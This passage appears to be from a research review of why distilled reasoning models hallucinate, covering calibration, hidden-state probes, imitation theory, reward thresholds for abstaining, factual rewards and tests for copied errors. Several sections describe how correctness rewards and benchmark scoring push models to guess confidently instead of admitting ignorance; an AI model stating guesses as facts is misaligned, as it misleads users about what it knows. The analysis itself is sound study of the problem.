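QwQ-32B did best in every column. The distilled model trailed it by 6 to 13 points on MedConceptsQA and by 5 on PopQA. These are accuracy scores, and a wrong choice among four options is not quite the same as a false statement the model produced itself.

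The distilled model beat its base model throughout, which does not fit the idea that distillation damages recall. Part of the gain probably comes from following the answer format better, because the base model scored 22.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. On PopQA, where the models had to produce the answer themselves, the distilled model also beat the chat model. However, Yao and colleagues found that the same distilled model was less accurate than its base model on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The prompts may explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues left out the worked examples, which help a base model more than a model that has already learned to answer questions.

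QwQ and the distilled model were also trained on different data, and Alibaba has not published full details of how it trained QwQ. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot account for all such differences between released models.

### Consistency across repeated answers

Another possible cause of hallucination is that reasoning training makes a model too sure of itself. The confidence that models state is one measure of this, but Yao and colleagues used another that does not depend on what the model says about itself. They asked each TriviaQA question 10 times and took the most common answer. The confidence in that answer is its share of the 10 responses:

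$$P(a) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where *a* is the most common answer and the sum counts the responses that agree with it. A model that gives the same name 8 times out of 10 has a confidence of 80 percent. From these values they computed the ECE.

The table gives the ECE of four reasoning models and their counterparts, along with each model's change in TriviaQA accuracy and the average change in its weights (discussed below).

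| Model | Training | ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | Average weight change (× 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | SFT+RL | 0.146 → 0.120 | +2.7 | 1.153 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL-only | 0.114 → 0.156 | −20.1 | 0.004 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 0.112 → 0.127 | −5.7 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distilled | 0.110 → 0.183 | +1.7 | 0.159 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that SFT followed by RL improves calibration and that either method alone makes it worse. The changes in ECE go in those directions, but there is only one SFT+RL model, and the sizes of the changes do not support a link with hallucination. Of the two distilled models, Qwen3-14B had by far the larger rise in ECE, yet its accuracy went up. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost 5.7 points of accuracy with only a slight rise in ECE. It was also about as well calibrated as GLM-4-Z1-32B, whose counterpart had the highest ECE in the table.

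Differences in sampling settings could account for some of these changes. Yao and colleagues ran the Qwen2.5 models at a temperature of 0.7, sampling from the most likely tokens that together made up 80 percent of the probability. They ran DeepSeek's distilled models at a temperature of 0.6 with a 95 percent cutoff. Both settings affect how often a model repeats an answer, and this measure of confidence depends on that repetition.

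### The hidden-state probe

A model may answer too confidently even though its internal states contain information about whether it can answer correctly. If so, a developer could perhaps train the model to use that information, or build a detector that reads it. Yao and colleagues investigated whether reasoning training preserves this information.

Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for every token, called the *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Yao and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state at the last token of each TriviaQA question, before the model had written anything, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They held out 20 percent of the questions for testing. If the probe does well on those questions, the hidden state contains information about how likely the model is to be right.

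The paper reports that the probes did better for SFT+RL models than for their counterparts, but worse for RL-only and distilled models than for theirs. It concludes from this that miscalibration is rooted in the hidden states. But the probe results are almost identical to the same models' accuracies on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning model | Probe, counterpart | TriviaQA, counterpart | Probe, reasoning model | TriviaQA, reasoning model |
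|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 68.1 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.1 | 61.1 | 65.1 | 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 54.5 | 54.5 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 53.9 | 45.4 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 63.2 | 63.2 | 47.2 | 47.2 |

Nine of the ten probe results match the models' TriviaQA accuracies to the first decimal place, which is too many to be a coincidence. The low figures are also implausible for a probe. The result for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero is 15.5 percent, but the model failed on 84.5 percent of the questions, so a probe that always predicted failure would be right about 84.5 percent of the time. Even on a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, random guessing would score about 50 percent. The table probably contains TriviaQA accuracies by mistake.

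No corrected version seems to exist, as the bibliography dblp lists only the original preprint. Until the real results appear, the probe experiment is not evidence for or against the claim that distillation removes a model's internal sense of what it knows.

Even with correct figures, worse probe performance on a reasoning model would not necessarily mean that training had erased anything. The probe reads the hidden state before the trace begins, but the model's answer also depends on what it writes in the trace. A long trace could therefore make the outcome harder to predict in advance.

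### How far training moves a model

Distillation might also make a model forget facts through *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material overwrites the weights that stored earlier knowledge. If that were the main cause of hallucination, models whose weights changed more should hallucinate more.

Yao and colleagues found no such pattern. They measured the average absolute difference between each reasoning model's weights and those of its base model, shown in the last column of the calibration table. GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights changed almost 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero's, yet it gained accuracy on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. This counts against a simple account in which more change means more forgetting. (The paper's own conclusion reverses the argument and suggests that too little change may explain the hallucination. Four models are not enough to support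 that either.)

An average over all the weights is a crude measure, because a small change to some weights can matter more than a large change to others, and the typical size of a weight differs between model families. One of the figures for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B may also be wrong, because the average change over the whole model is larger than the change in any of the three groups of weights that Yao and colleagues list separately, and those groups make up nearly the whole model.

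Zhang and colleagues compared the models' hidden states rather than their weights. They wrote each of 100 medical procedure codes as a question ("What is the description of the medical code 87.15?") and as a statement that includes the right description. They fed both to the base model and the three models derived from it, then compared the hidden states at each of the 64 layers by *cosine similarity*. A similarity of 1 means that two hidden states point in the same direction, and lower values mean that they differ more.

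| Compared with the base model | Questions | Statements | Questions, middle layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.950 | 0.961 | 0.942 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.808 | 0.892 | 0.718 |

The distilled model differs far more from the base model than the other two do. The chat model was also trained with SFT, so SFT alone does not explain the larger difference. In all three models trained from the base model, the hidden states changed more for questions than for statements. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that training mainly changes how a model processes a question and leaves its stored facts largely intact.

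The study links the distilled model's large shift to its poor recall, but similarity measures how much a hidden state changed, not whether the change did harm. The distilled model changed most and still did better than the base model on the benchmark that supplied these codes. The study also covers only one distilled model, so the shift could be due to DeepSeek's training data, which is mostly mathematics and code, rather than to distillation in general.

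### Tests that change one thing

Stronger evidence about causes comes from tests that keep a model's weights fixed and change its instructions, its settings or the text it continues from.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models on things that do not exist, varies how long a model reasons. Reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning models overall, but longer reasoning did not increase the hallucination rate. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a lower rate at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one. Long traces therefore do not seem to cause hallucination by themselves. However, GPT-OSS-20B often reached its token limit at the medium and high settings, and an unfinished response may contain no false answer to count.

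Pipis and colleagues found that raising the temperature made loops rarer in every model, so loops depend partly on the settings. The students' responses were still longer than the teacher's, which suggests that randomness lets a student escape a loop without correcting what it failed to learn. They also cut off one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's traces just before the final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it at a temperature of zero. QwQ did not loop and made substantial progress, so the preceding text did not make the loop inevitable, and the cause lay in the student. This test used a single mathematics problem, and the student's small size could be the reason it looped.

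Zhang and colleagues' structured prompts test whether a model has facts that it normally fails to retrieve. On MedConceptsQA, these prompts raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 54.1 to 71.7 percent, while R1's rose only from 77.8 to 79.2. The gap shrank from 24 points to under 8. Since V3's weights did not change, most of R1's advantage on this test must come from better use of knowledge that V3 also has.

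The instructions put reasoning before the answer only in the structured format. In the format with an explanation, they put the answer first. V3 might have gained as much from reasoning freely before it chose, so comparing these prompts does not show that recalling the hierarchy itself helped.

The structured prompt raised the distilled Qwen model's MedConceptsQA score by 7 points and roughly halved its gap with QwQ, from 10.7 points to 5.8. Some of its errors on that benchmark were therefore failures to retrieve stored knowledge. On PopQA, the same approach closed the gap between V3 and R1, which both scored 56.9 percent, but the distilled model's score fell from 33.2 to 32.8 percent. The chat model of the same size gained less than a point, so this lack of improvement is not specific to distillation. A 32-billion-parameter model may have fewer stored facts for a better prompt to bring out.

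## Why both imitation and correctness rewards can encourage guessing

DeepSeek's distilled students attempt nearly every factual question, and RL on mathematics or code did not change that. Theory suggests that imitation is one cause, since a student that copies a more knowledgeable teacher can learn to state things it doesn't know. It also suggests that a reward for correct answers does little to stop this, because a guess sometimes earns the reward and "I don't know" never does.

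### A teacher that knows more than its student

OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued in an April 2023 lecture at UC Berkeley that training a model to imitate correct answers can teach it to guess. Berkeley News covered the lecture in *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*. He described a model's stored facts as a kind of graph, and fine-tuning as learning how to read answers off it. The Decoder reported his examples, which involve Star Wars. If a model already knows the genre of Star Wars, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" teaches it to say what it knows. If it has never seen the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training it to answer "Solo" teaches it to produce plausible titles, and it carries this habit over to other questions. Training a model to decline a question it could have answered teaches it to withhold what it knows.

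The people who write training examples can't avoid either mistake, because they don't know which facts the model has stored. Schulman argued that the same problem arises when another model writes the examples. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, added that a model trained this way may learn to decline questions that it could answer but its teacher could not.

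The effect could be large. Suppose a student can't tell which of ten names answers a question. Its teacher gives the right name 90 percent of the time, each of the nine wrong names 1 percent of the time, and "I don't know" 1 percent of the time. Over many such questions, the student minimises its cross-entropy loss by matching the teacher's average, giving each name 9.9 percent of the time and "I don't know" 1 percent of the time. The teacher is wrong on 9 percent of these questions and the student on 89 percent, although both say "I don't know" equally often.

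Every base model has such gaps. *Why language models hallucinate*, a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, derives a lower bound on errors for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the pretraining text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Leo Gao had made a similar argument in 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. A model that imitates a better-informed person asks for information as rarely as that person does, guesses what it doesn't know, and then acts as if it had observed the answers. Gao pointed out that weaker ability can have a similar effect, since a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates will use a calculator too rarely. This version fits DeepSeek's students better, because most of their training text is mathematics and code rather than obscure facts. A student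 could learn to guess by copying confident steps that it can't work out for itself, though the habit would then have to carry over from mathematics to names and dates.

Readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so the model might learn the new fact instead of learning to guess. They also cited OpenAI's InstructGPT experiments, in which models trained only by SFT hallucinated less than both the base models and the models with RL. Another reader replied that this result pooled models of different sizes, and that SFT's advantage over RL appeared only in the largest. InstructGPT also measured hallucination on tasks that supply a text to work from, so the result is weak evidence about recall.

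### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the first objection. They fine-tuned a model on factual questions without supporting documents and varied the share of examples whose answers it didn't already know. The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate about other facts rose in proportion. The objection is partly right because a model can learn new facts through fine-tuning, but learning them makes its other answers less reliable.

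The effect also depends on how long training runs. OpenAI's paper summarises the finding as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise. DeepSeek trained its student models for only two or three passes over their data, which may have left many new facts unlearned and limited the harm.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews the research that followed. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model can't answer a question, its response resembles the responses to unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. The model should therefore produce confident names if those examples contain them, and decline if the examples contain "I don't know". None of DeepSeek's reasoning traces contain "I don't know" responses. Sun and colleagues (2025) found that learning a new fact makes its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts, which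 would produce false statements even if the model had no general habit of guessing.

These tests support the mechanism, but they don't measure how large its effect is in reasoning models. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately included new facts in their training questions, but no one has published a count of how many of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples depend on facts its student models lacked. Imitation can also add useful knowledge, as it did in the medical experiments described earlier.

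Distillation may hide a teacher's uncertainty even when teacher and student have the same knowledge. A teacher might give one answer 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. Standard distillation samples one response to each prompt, so the student is trained on only one of the two answers. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, found that this makes each student's answers vary too little, while students trained separately still differ from one another. They recommend averaging several of the teacher's responses, and prove that this reduces noise in a simple linear model. DeepSeek sampled more than one response per prompt, but its filter for correct answers removed most of the evidence of the teacher's uncertainty.

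### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation changes the argument about imitation, because the student's own mistakes come up for correction. The usual loss is

$$\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr),$$

where *y* is the student's own text and the KL divergence *D* measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The loss is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers very unlikely.

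This correction doesn't remove the gap in knowledge between teacher and student. When the teacher can answer a question correctly, it gives a low probability to "I don't know" as well as to the student's wrong names. In the example with ten names, the student that minimises this loss declines about 6 percent of the questions instead of 1 percent, and still answers about 85 percent of all questions incorrectly.

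Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied a version in which the teacher is the same model as the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The model also states a confidence after each answer, so the student learns the teacher's confidence along with its reasoning. They prove three propositions:

- The teacher's chance of success depends on the extra information, so the student can't work it out from the question alone.
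- The extra information makes the teacher's responses less varied on average than the question alone would justify. A student that imitates them learns to show less uncertainty than it should.
- Developers choose extra information that helps. The teacher therefore succeeds more often than the student would, and its confidence is too high for the student to copy.

Only the third proposition implies overconfidence. Under the first, the student can't match the teacher exactly, but its errors could go in either direction. A model with less varied responses isn't overconfident if its confidence matches its accuracy. If a model solves 50 percent of a set of problems alone and 95 percent when given the solutions, training it to copy the confidence it has with the solutions would leave it 45 points too confident when it works alone.

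Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested two forms of the method, SDFT and SDPO, on science questions and tasks that require software tools. The table gives each model's average stated confidence in percent, with the gap between confidence and accuracy in brackets.

| Model and task | Before | After SDFT | After SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 (58.7) | 97.2 (48.1) | 93.5 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tools | 97.1 (32.4) | 99.6 (32.0) | 97.3 (31.1) |
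| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, science | 83.1 (49.3) | 88.2 (43.0) | 94.9 (31.9) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, tools | 91.1 (36.7) | 98.1 (30.5) | 98.5 (30.5) |

Stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose faster, so the gap between them narrowed each time. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that distillation made overconfidence worse, although overconfidence remained, in most cases at 30 points or more. In one case, the confidence scores also became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. After SDFT, Qwen3-8B claimed near-certainty almost every time on the tool tasks, so the chance that it gave a right answer strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 40 to 9 percent.

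Another experiment supports the view that the student copies confidence that its own accuracy doesn't justify. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had the student attempt each training question several times, then replaced the confidence expressed in the training text with the share of attempts it got right. On science questions, this lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE to 0.266, from 0.486 after SDFT, without reducing accuracy.

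RL with a correctness reward (GRPO) did not do clearly better than SDPO, which gave a lower ECE in three of the four combinations of model and task, though two of those differences were tiny. These results concern stated confidence, not abstention, and the teacher was not a larger model with more facts in its weights, so they test only indirectly the kind of on-policy distillation that Alibaba used for Qwen3-14B.

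### When a guess pays

Schulman proposed RL as the remedy. He said a model could learn how to express doubt from SFT and when to express it from RL. Goldberg likewise expected RL to teach a model to abstain, because made-up answers would score badly. Whether this works depends on how the reward for a wrong answer compares with the reward for abstaining.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

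$$p - c(1-p),$$

which is above zero when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With *c* = 0, the threshold is zero. A guess with a 5 percent chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, more than "I don't know" earns. With *c* = 1, the threshold is 50 percent. The same guess loses 0.90 points on average, while an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right gains 0.20.

The larger the penalty for a wrong answer, the more confident a model should be before it answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4 to grade systems that answer from retrieved documents, which sets the confidence threshold at 80 percent. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) includes a penalty of 100 in some of its prompts for 11 frontier models, which means they should answer only when more than 99 percent sure.

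The usual reward for reasoning problems has *c* = 0, so it never favours abstaining. To see the effect on training, suppose a model trained with GRPO responds to a question 16 times, giving 4 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 6 abstentions.

| | Advantage with *c* = 0 | Advantage with *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.73 | +1.44 |
| "I don't know" | −0.58 | +0.16 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −1.12 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training makes "I don't know" less likely, just as it does a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, training makes "I don't know" slightly more likely, because fewer than half of the model's attempts were right. If 6 attempts had been right and 4 wrong, training would again have made it less likely.

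When no answer in a group of sampled answers is correct, the group gives no training signal, so a correctness reward discourages abstention only on questions where some guesses succeed. RL would make a model guess at questions it has no chance of answering only if the habit spread from questions where guessing worked.

A developer who keeps only a teacher's correct traces for distillation applies the same rule as a reward with *c* = 0, because this filter keeps the teacher's lucky guesses and discards its abstentions.

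Adding a penalty may not be enough for a model that never declines. Goldberg notes that RL can't reinforce "I don't know" if the model doesn't produce it, and suggests first using some SFT to teach the phrase. This is a practical problem for DeepSeek's students, since R1-Distill-Qwen-32B declined only about 1.5 percent of factual questions. If its abstentions were spread evenly over all questions, only about a fifth of groups of 16 responses would contain one. The low starting rate also helps explain why RL left the students' abstention counts almost unchanged, since the counts could hardly fall further.

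OpenAI's paper applies the argument to benchmarks, proving that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines use this kind of scoring. The tenth, WildBench, rates responses on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its instructions than a passable answer that contains a false statement. Developers who tune models for such tests have a reason to encourage guessing, whichever training method they use.

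The paper recommends stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a mistake. A threshold of 90 percent gives a penalty of 9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.) Stating the threshold lets the same model guess freely on a quiz and be cautious with medical questions.

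In practice, models sometimes behave as if wrong answers were penalised. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated that Google's Gemma 27B, when allowed to abstain and given no stated threshold, tended to decline to answer when its confidence fell below about 39 percent. A model maximising its score would do this if it lost about 0.63 points for a wrong answer.

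### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how a correctness reward affects abstention. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them word problems that lack necessary information and factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. Each prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know.

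RL lowered the refusal rate of every model, a drop that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent of the impossible word problems before RL and 8 percent after it. After RL, most models refused fewer than 10 percent of the questions in each test.

They then repeated the training with 10 percent of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini had made these by, for example, deleting a condition or making it vague. For these problems, only "I don't know" earned the reward. The table shows the results, in percent, after ordinary RL and after RL with the unanswerable problems.

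| Model | Refused, word problems | Refused, factual questions | Accuracy, GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 |

Three of the four models learned to refuse from training on mathematics alone, and they also refused on factual questions. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems, about 30 percent. Accuracy usually fell by a few points, but it fell further as the share grew. Replacing half of the problems with unanswerable ones lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55 to 45 percent.

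The threshold rule explains why this works. If a model assigns a 10 percent chance to a problem having no answer, "I don't know" now earns 0.1 points on average. Guessing earns less than that when the model's chance of solving an answerable problem is below about 11 percent. Unanswerable problems therefore have an effect similar to a small penalty, as long as the model can't easily distinguish them from answerable ones.

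The factual test contained only questions that nobody can answer, not questions whose answers the model happens not to know. A model that refused every factual question would therefore score 100 percent. Shi and colleagues tested accuracy only on mathematics, so their results don't show whether the retrained models still answered ordinary factual questions. None of the models they retrained was a distilled reasoning model. Wei, Yang and colleagues did test ordinary factual questions, and a correctness reward almost eliminated abstention there too.

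### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng offer a different explanation for hallucination after RL, based on what happens in training when right answers are rare. They assume a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for any other.

Their first theorem concerns the gradient, the change to the weights that each sampled answer suggests. A wrong answer gives a gradient of zero. With a probability *p* of a right answer *y*\*, the variance of the gradient is on the order of

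$$p(1-p)\,\bigl\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\bigr\|^2,$$

where π_θ(*y*\* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives that answer to the question *x*. Li and Ng conclude that the variance is extremely high when *p* is small and that this makes training unstable.

Their formula implies the opposite, because for a given size of gradient, *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as right answers become rarer. The variation relative to the average gradient does grow, since the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √((1 − *p*)/*p*). This claim about relative variation appears in the proof but not in the theorem.

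| Chance of a right answer | *p*(1 − *p*) | Standard deviation divided by mean | Groups of 16 with no right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.0 | Almost none |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3.0 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 9.9 | 85% |

The claim about instability is reasonable in this relative sense. When a model is right 1 percent of the time, most groups of 16 answers produce no update, and a rare success produces a sudden large one. GRPO makes that update larger because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives a single right answer among 16 an advantage of about 3.9. This noise slows learning but does not favour falsehoods. On average the updates still make right answers more likely, and the derivation does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions.

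The second theorem states that a model must keep the entropy of its answers, a measure of how varied they are, above some minimum, or it might never find a right answer. Li and Ng argue that this variety raises the risk of hallucination. The minimum follows from the proof's assumption that the model gives every unexplored answer at least a small probability. Ordinary RL doesn't enforce this minimum, and a model's answers can become less varied during training. A user can also reduce the randomness after training by lowering the temperature.

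The third theorem is that a model can get stuck on a wrong answer. If it always gives the same wrong answer to a question, it never earns a reward, so the gradient is zero and training on that question has no effect. This is correct, although the theorem calls this state a local optimum and the proof calls it a local minimum on a flat plateau. It explains why RL may fail to remove an existing error, but not why RL would add new ones. A model that always says "I don't know" is stuck in the same way. Training on other questions can still move a model off the plateau, because it changes the same weights. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, RL taught models to answer some questions that they had failed 128 times in a row.

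The theorems also can't explain why the distilled students in Li and Ng's own comparison hallucinated more, since those students weren't trained with RL themselves. The threshold argument explains more of the evidence, because it applies to filtered traces as well as to rewards and predicts the loss of abstention that several studies have measured.

### Rewards that check the facts

If rewarding only the final answer causes part of the problem, checking the facts as well should help. Li and Ng tested this with FSPO. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (*KnowRL*, 2025) and Luo, Peng and colleagues (*Only Say What You Know*, 2026) also trained models with factual rewards, starting mainly from distilled models. The table gives results before and after training. None of the three papers reports how often the models abstained.

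| Method | Starting model | Distilled? | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSPO | Qwen2.5-7B | No | Untruthful answers, TruthfulQA (lower is better) | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| FSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | The same | 63.3% | 46.0% |
| FSPO | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | The same | 73.6% | 58.9% |
| KnowRL | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | Right answers per SimpleQA question attempted | 1.9% | 4.6% |
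| KnowRL | Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview | Yes, then RL | The same | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| RL on VeriScore | Qwen3-4B | Yes | VeriScore, long answers | 60.6 | 59.9 |
| RL on VeriScore | Qwen3-8B | Yes | The same | 65.6 | 65.2 |
| RL on VeriScore | Qwen3-14B | Yes | The same | 67.5 | 69.2 |
| RL on VeriScore | Llama-3.1-8B | Cold start only | The same | 61.5 | 68.0 |

FSPO checks each sentence of a trace against Wikipedia passages supplied with the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the usual reward for a correct answer. It also adjusts each sentence's advantage separately. If a trace reaches the right answer through a false statement, training makes the trace as a whole more likely but that statement less likely, whereas ordinary RL would reinforce both.

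Li and Ng trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. Untruthful answers on TruthfulQA fell by 15 to 20 points in all three models, and accuracy on mathematics rose. On HaluEval, FSPO did better than GRPO with the same data, so the factual reward helped beyond the extra training. The fall on TruthfulQA is harder to explain, because that benchmark counts answers such as "I have no comment" as truthful, and the models may simply have abstained more often. But declining to answer earns no reward in training, so better recall or more careful reasoning is a more likely cause.

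KnowRL is the more relevant test for this report because it starts from one of DeepSeek's students. Ren and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on about 1,800 of R1's traces for factual questions and then applied 150 steps of RL. In the first version of their paper, from June 2025, a right answer earned 2 points. Any other response earned

$$-1 + \min\left(\frac{N}{15},\, 1\right),$$

where *N* is the number of statements in the trace that Wikipedia supports. (A separate reward covered the format.) A trace with six supported statements and a wrong answer earned −0.6, and so did the same trace if it ended in "I don't know". Ren and colleagues present the method as a way to teach a model the limits of its knowledge, but this reward sets the threshold for guessing at zero.

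Most of the student's improvement came from SFT. Fine-tuning it on R1's traces for the RL questions, without RL, raised its SimpleQA score from 1.9 to 4.1 percent, compared with 4.6 percent for the full method. RL without the initial SFT lowered the score to 1.3 percent. These results suggest that imitation does not always make factual answers worse, at least when the traces concern factual questions. Because the score covers only attempted questions, the student could also have improved its score by declining more of the questions it would have got wrong. Even at its best, it was wrong on more than 90 percent of the questions it attempted.

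Luo, Peng and colleagues tested long answers, such as biographies. They rewarded models with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims, checks each one with a search engine, and combines the share of supported claims with the number of them. This reward barely changed the two smallest Qwen3 models and raised Qwen3-14B by less than 2 points. Llama-3.1-8B, which had only a short introduction to reasoning before RL, gained more than 6 points. Distilled models may have less to gain from factual rewards, but the two model families differ in too many other ways to be sure. An answer with no supported claims scores 0 on VeriScore, so the reward discourages abstention much as ordinary accuracy does. Methods that taught Qwen3-8B to abstain cut its score from 65.6 to 30.2.

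Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested another reward, RLCR, which penalises the squared difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it lowered Qwen3-8B's expected calibration error (ECE) on tool tasks from 0.304 to 0.175, but accuracy fell from 65.7 to 61.9 percent. On science questions, accuracy fell by almost 9 points and ECE improved only slightly.

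The largest gains in Luo and colleagues' experiments came from imitation. They had each model write its own reasoning, then used a search engine to check each step and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 rewrote the final answer to remove or soften anything that depended on an unreliable step, and the model learned to reproduce the labelled reasoning and the revised answer. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher raised it to 70.6. The labels record which claims this particular model gets wrong, information that Schulman said the writers of training examples lack.

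## Whether students copy a teacher's particular false claims

Distillation trains a student on the false sentences in its teacher's text as well as the true ones, so the student could learn specific false claims. If a trace names the wrong founder of a jazz band, the student may later name the same person. Experiments with planted errors and with translation models show that students can pick up particular mistakes from their teachers. However, no one appears to have published such a test on a distilled reasoning model, and most of the wrong answers DeepSeek's students give on SimpleQA are probably not copied from the teacher.

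### A test for copied answers

A shared wrong answer doesn't prove copying, because both models may have learned the same misconception elsewhere. A better test needs two teachers, A and B, and two students that start from the same base model. Both students train on the same questions, student A with teacher A's responses and student B with teacher B's. The test then uses new factual questions that teacher A and both students all get wrong. The excess agreement is

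$$E = P(\text{student A matches teacher A}) - P(\text{student B matches teacher A}),$$

where a match means giving the same wrong answer. Copying should make *E* positive.

In an invented example with 1,000 questions, teacher A and both students get the same 400 wrong. Student A gives teacher A's wrong answer to 120 of these (30 percent) and student B to 80 (20 percent). The excess is 10 points, or about 40 answers, which is more than three standard errors with 400 questions. If student A gives 900 wrong answers in total, those 40 are only about 4 percent, so a clear excess can explain very few of a student's errors.

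The comparison should also use teacher B's answers. If student A simply prefers popular wrong answers, it will agree more with both teachers.

A teacher may also have no fixed wrong answer to copy. In an example from OpenAI's paper on hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked the same question three times, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. A student that learned one of those dates could repeat it and still disagree with the teacher's next answer. The test should therefore compare the student's answers both with the text it trained on and with new answers from the teacher.

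Two studies have built much of what a test of copying requires. *Imprinting* (2026) trains students on the same science and mathematics questions, with responses from different teachers, to see whether attitudes to harmful requests pass from teacher to student. But it uses only correct responses, which excludes the wrong final answers that the test needs.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, distilled four small base models from three teachers on two sets of prompts, and kept the 19 students that improved. They tried to identify each student's teacher from four candidates by measuring how much more probable each candidate's text was under the student than under an earlier version of the same model. The true teacher's text almost always showed the largest increase. Without the earlier version for comparison, the method mostly failed, because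 some teachers' text is easy for any model to predict.

This shows that students learn wording specific to their teacher, but not whether they learn its false claims. Rawat and colleagues could test this by asking their student models factual questions. Their method also ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of QwQ-32B. If QwQ did learn from R1's text, it would be a poor choice for student B in a test on DeepSeek's students.

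### Agreement without copying

Two models often give the same wrong answer even when neither learned from the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 42 percent on the second. Wrong options picked at random would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time.

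On the larger leaderboard, agreement was 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors. Distillation usually makes a student more accurate, and that alone could bring its errors closer to its teacher's. The test therefore needs a second student with the same base model and similar accuracy.

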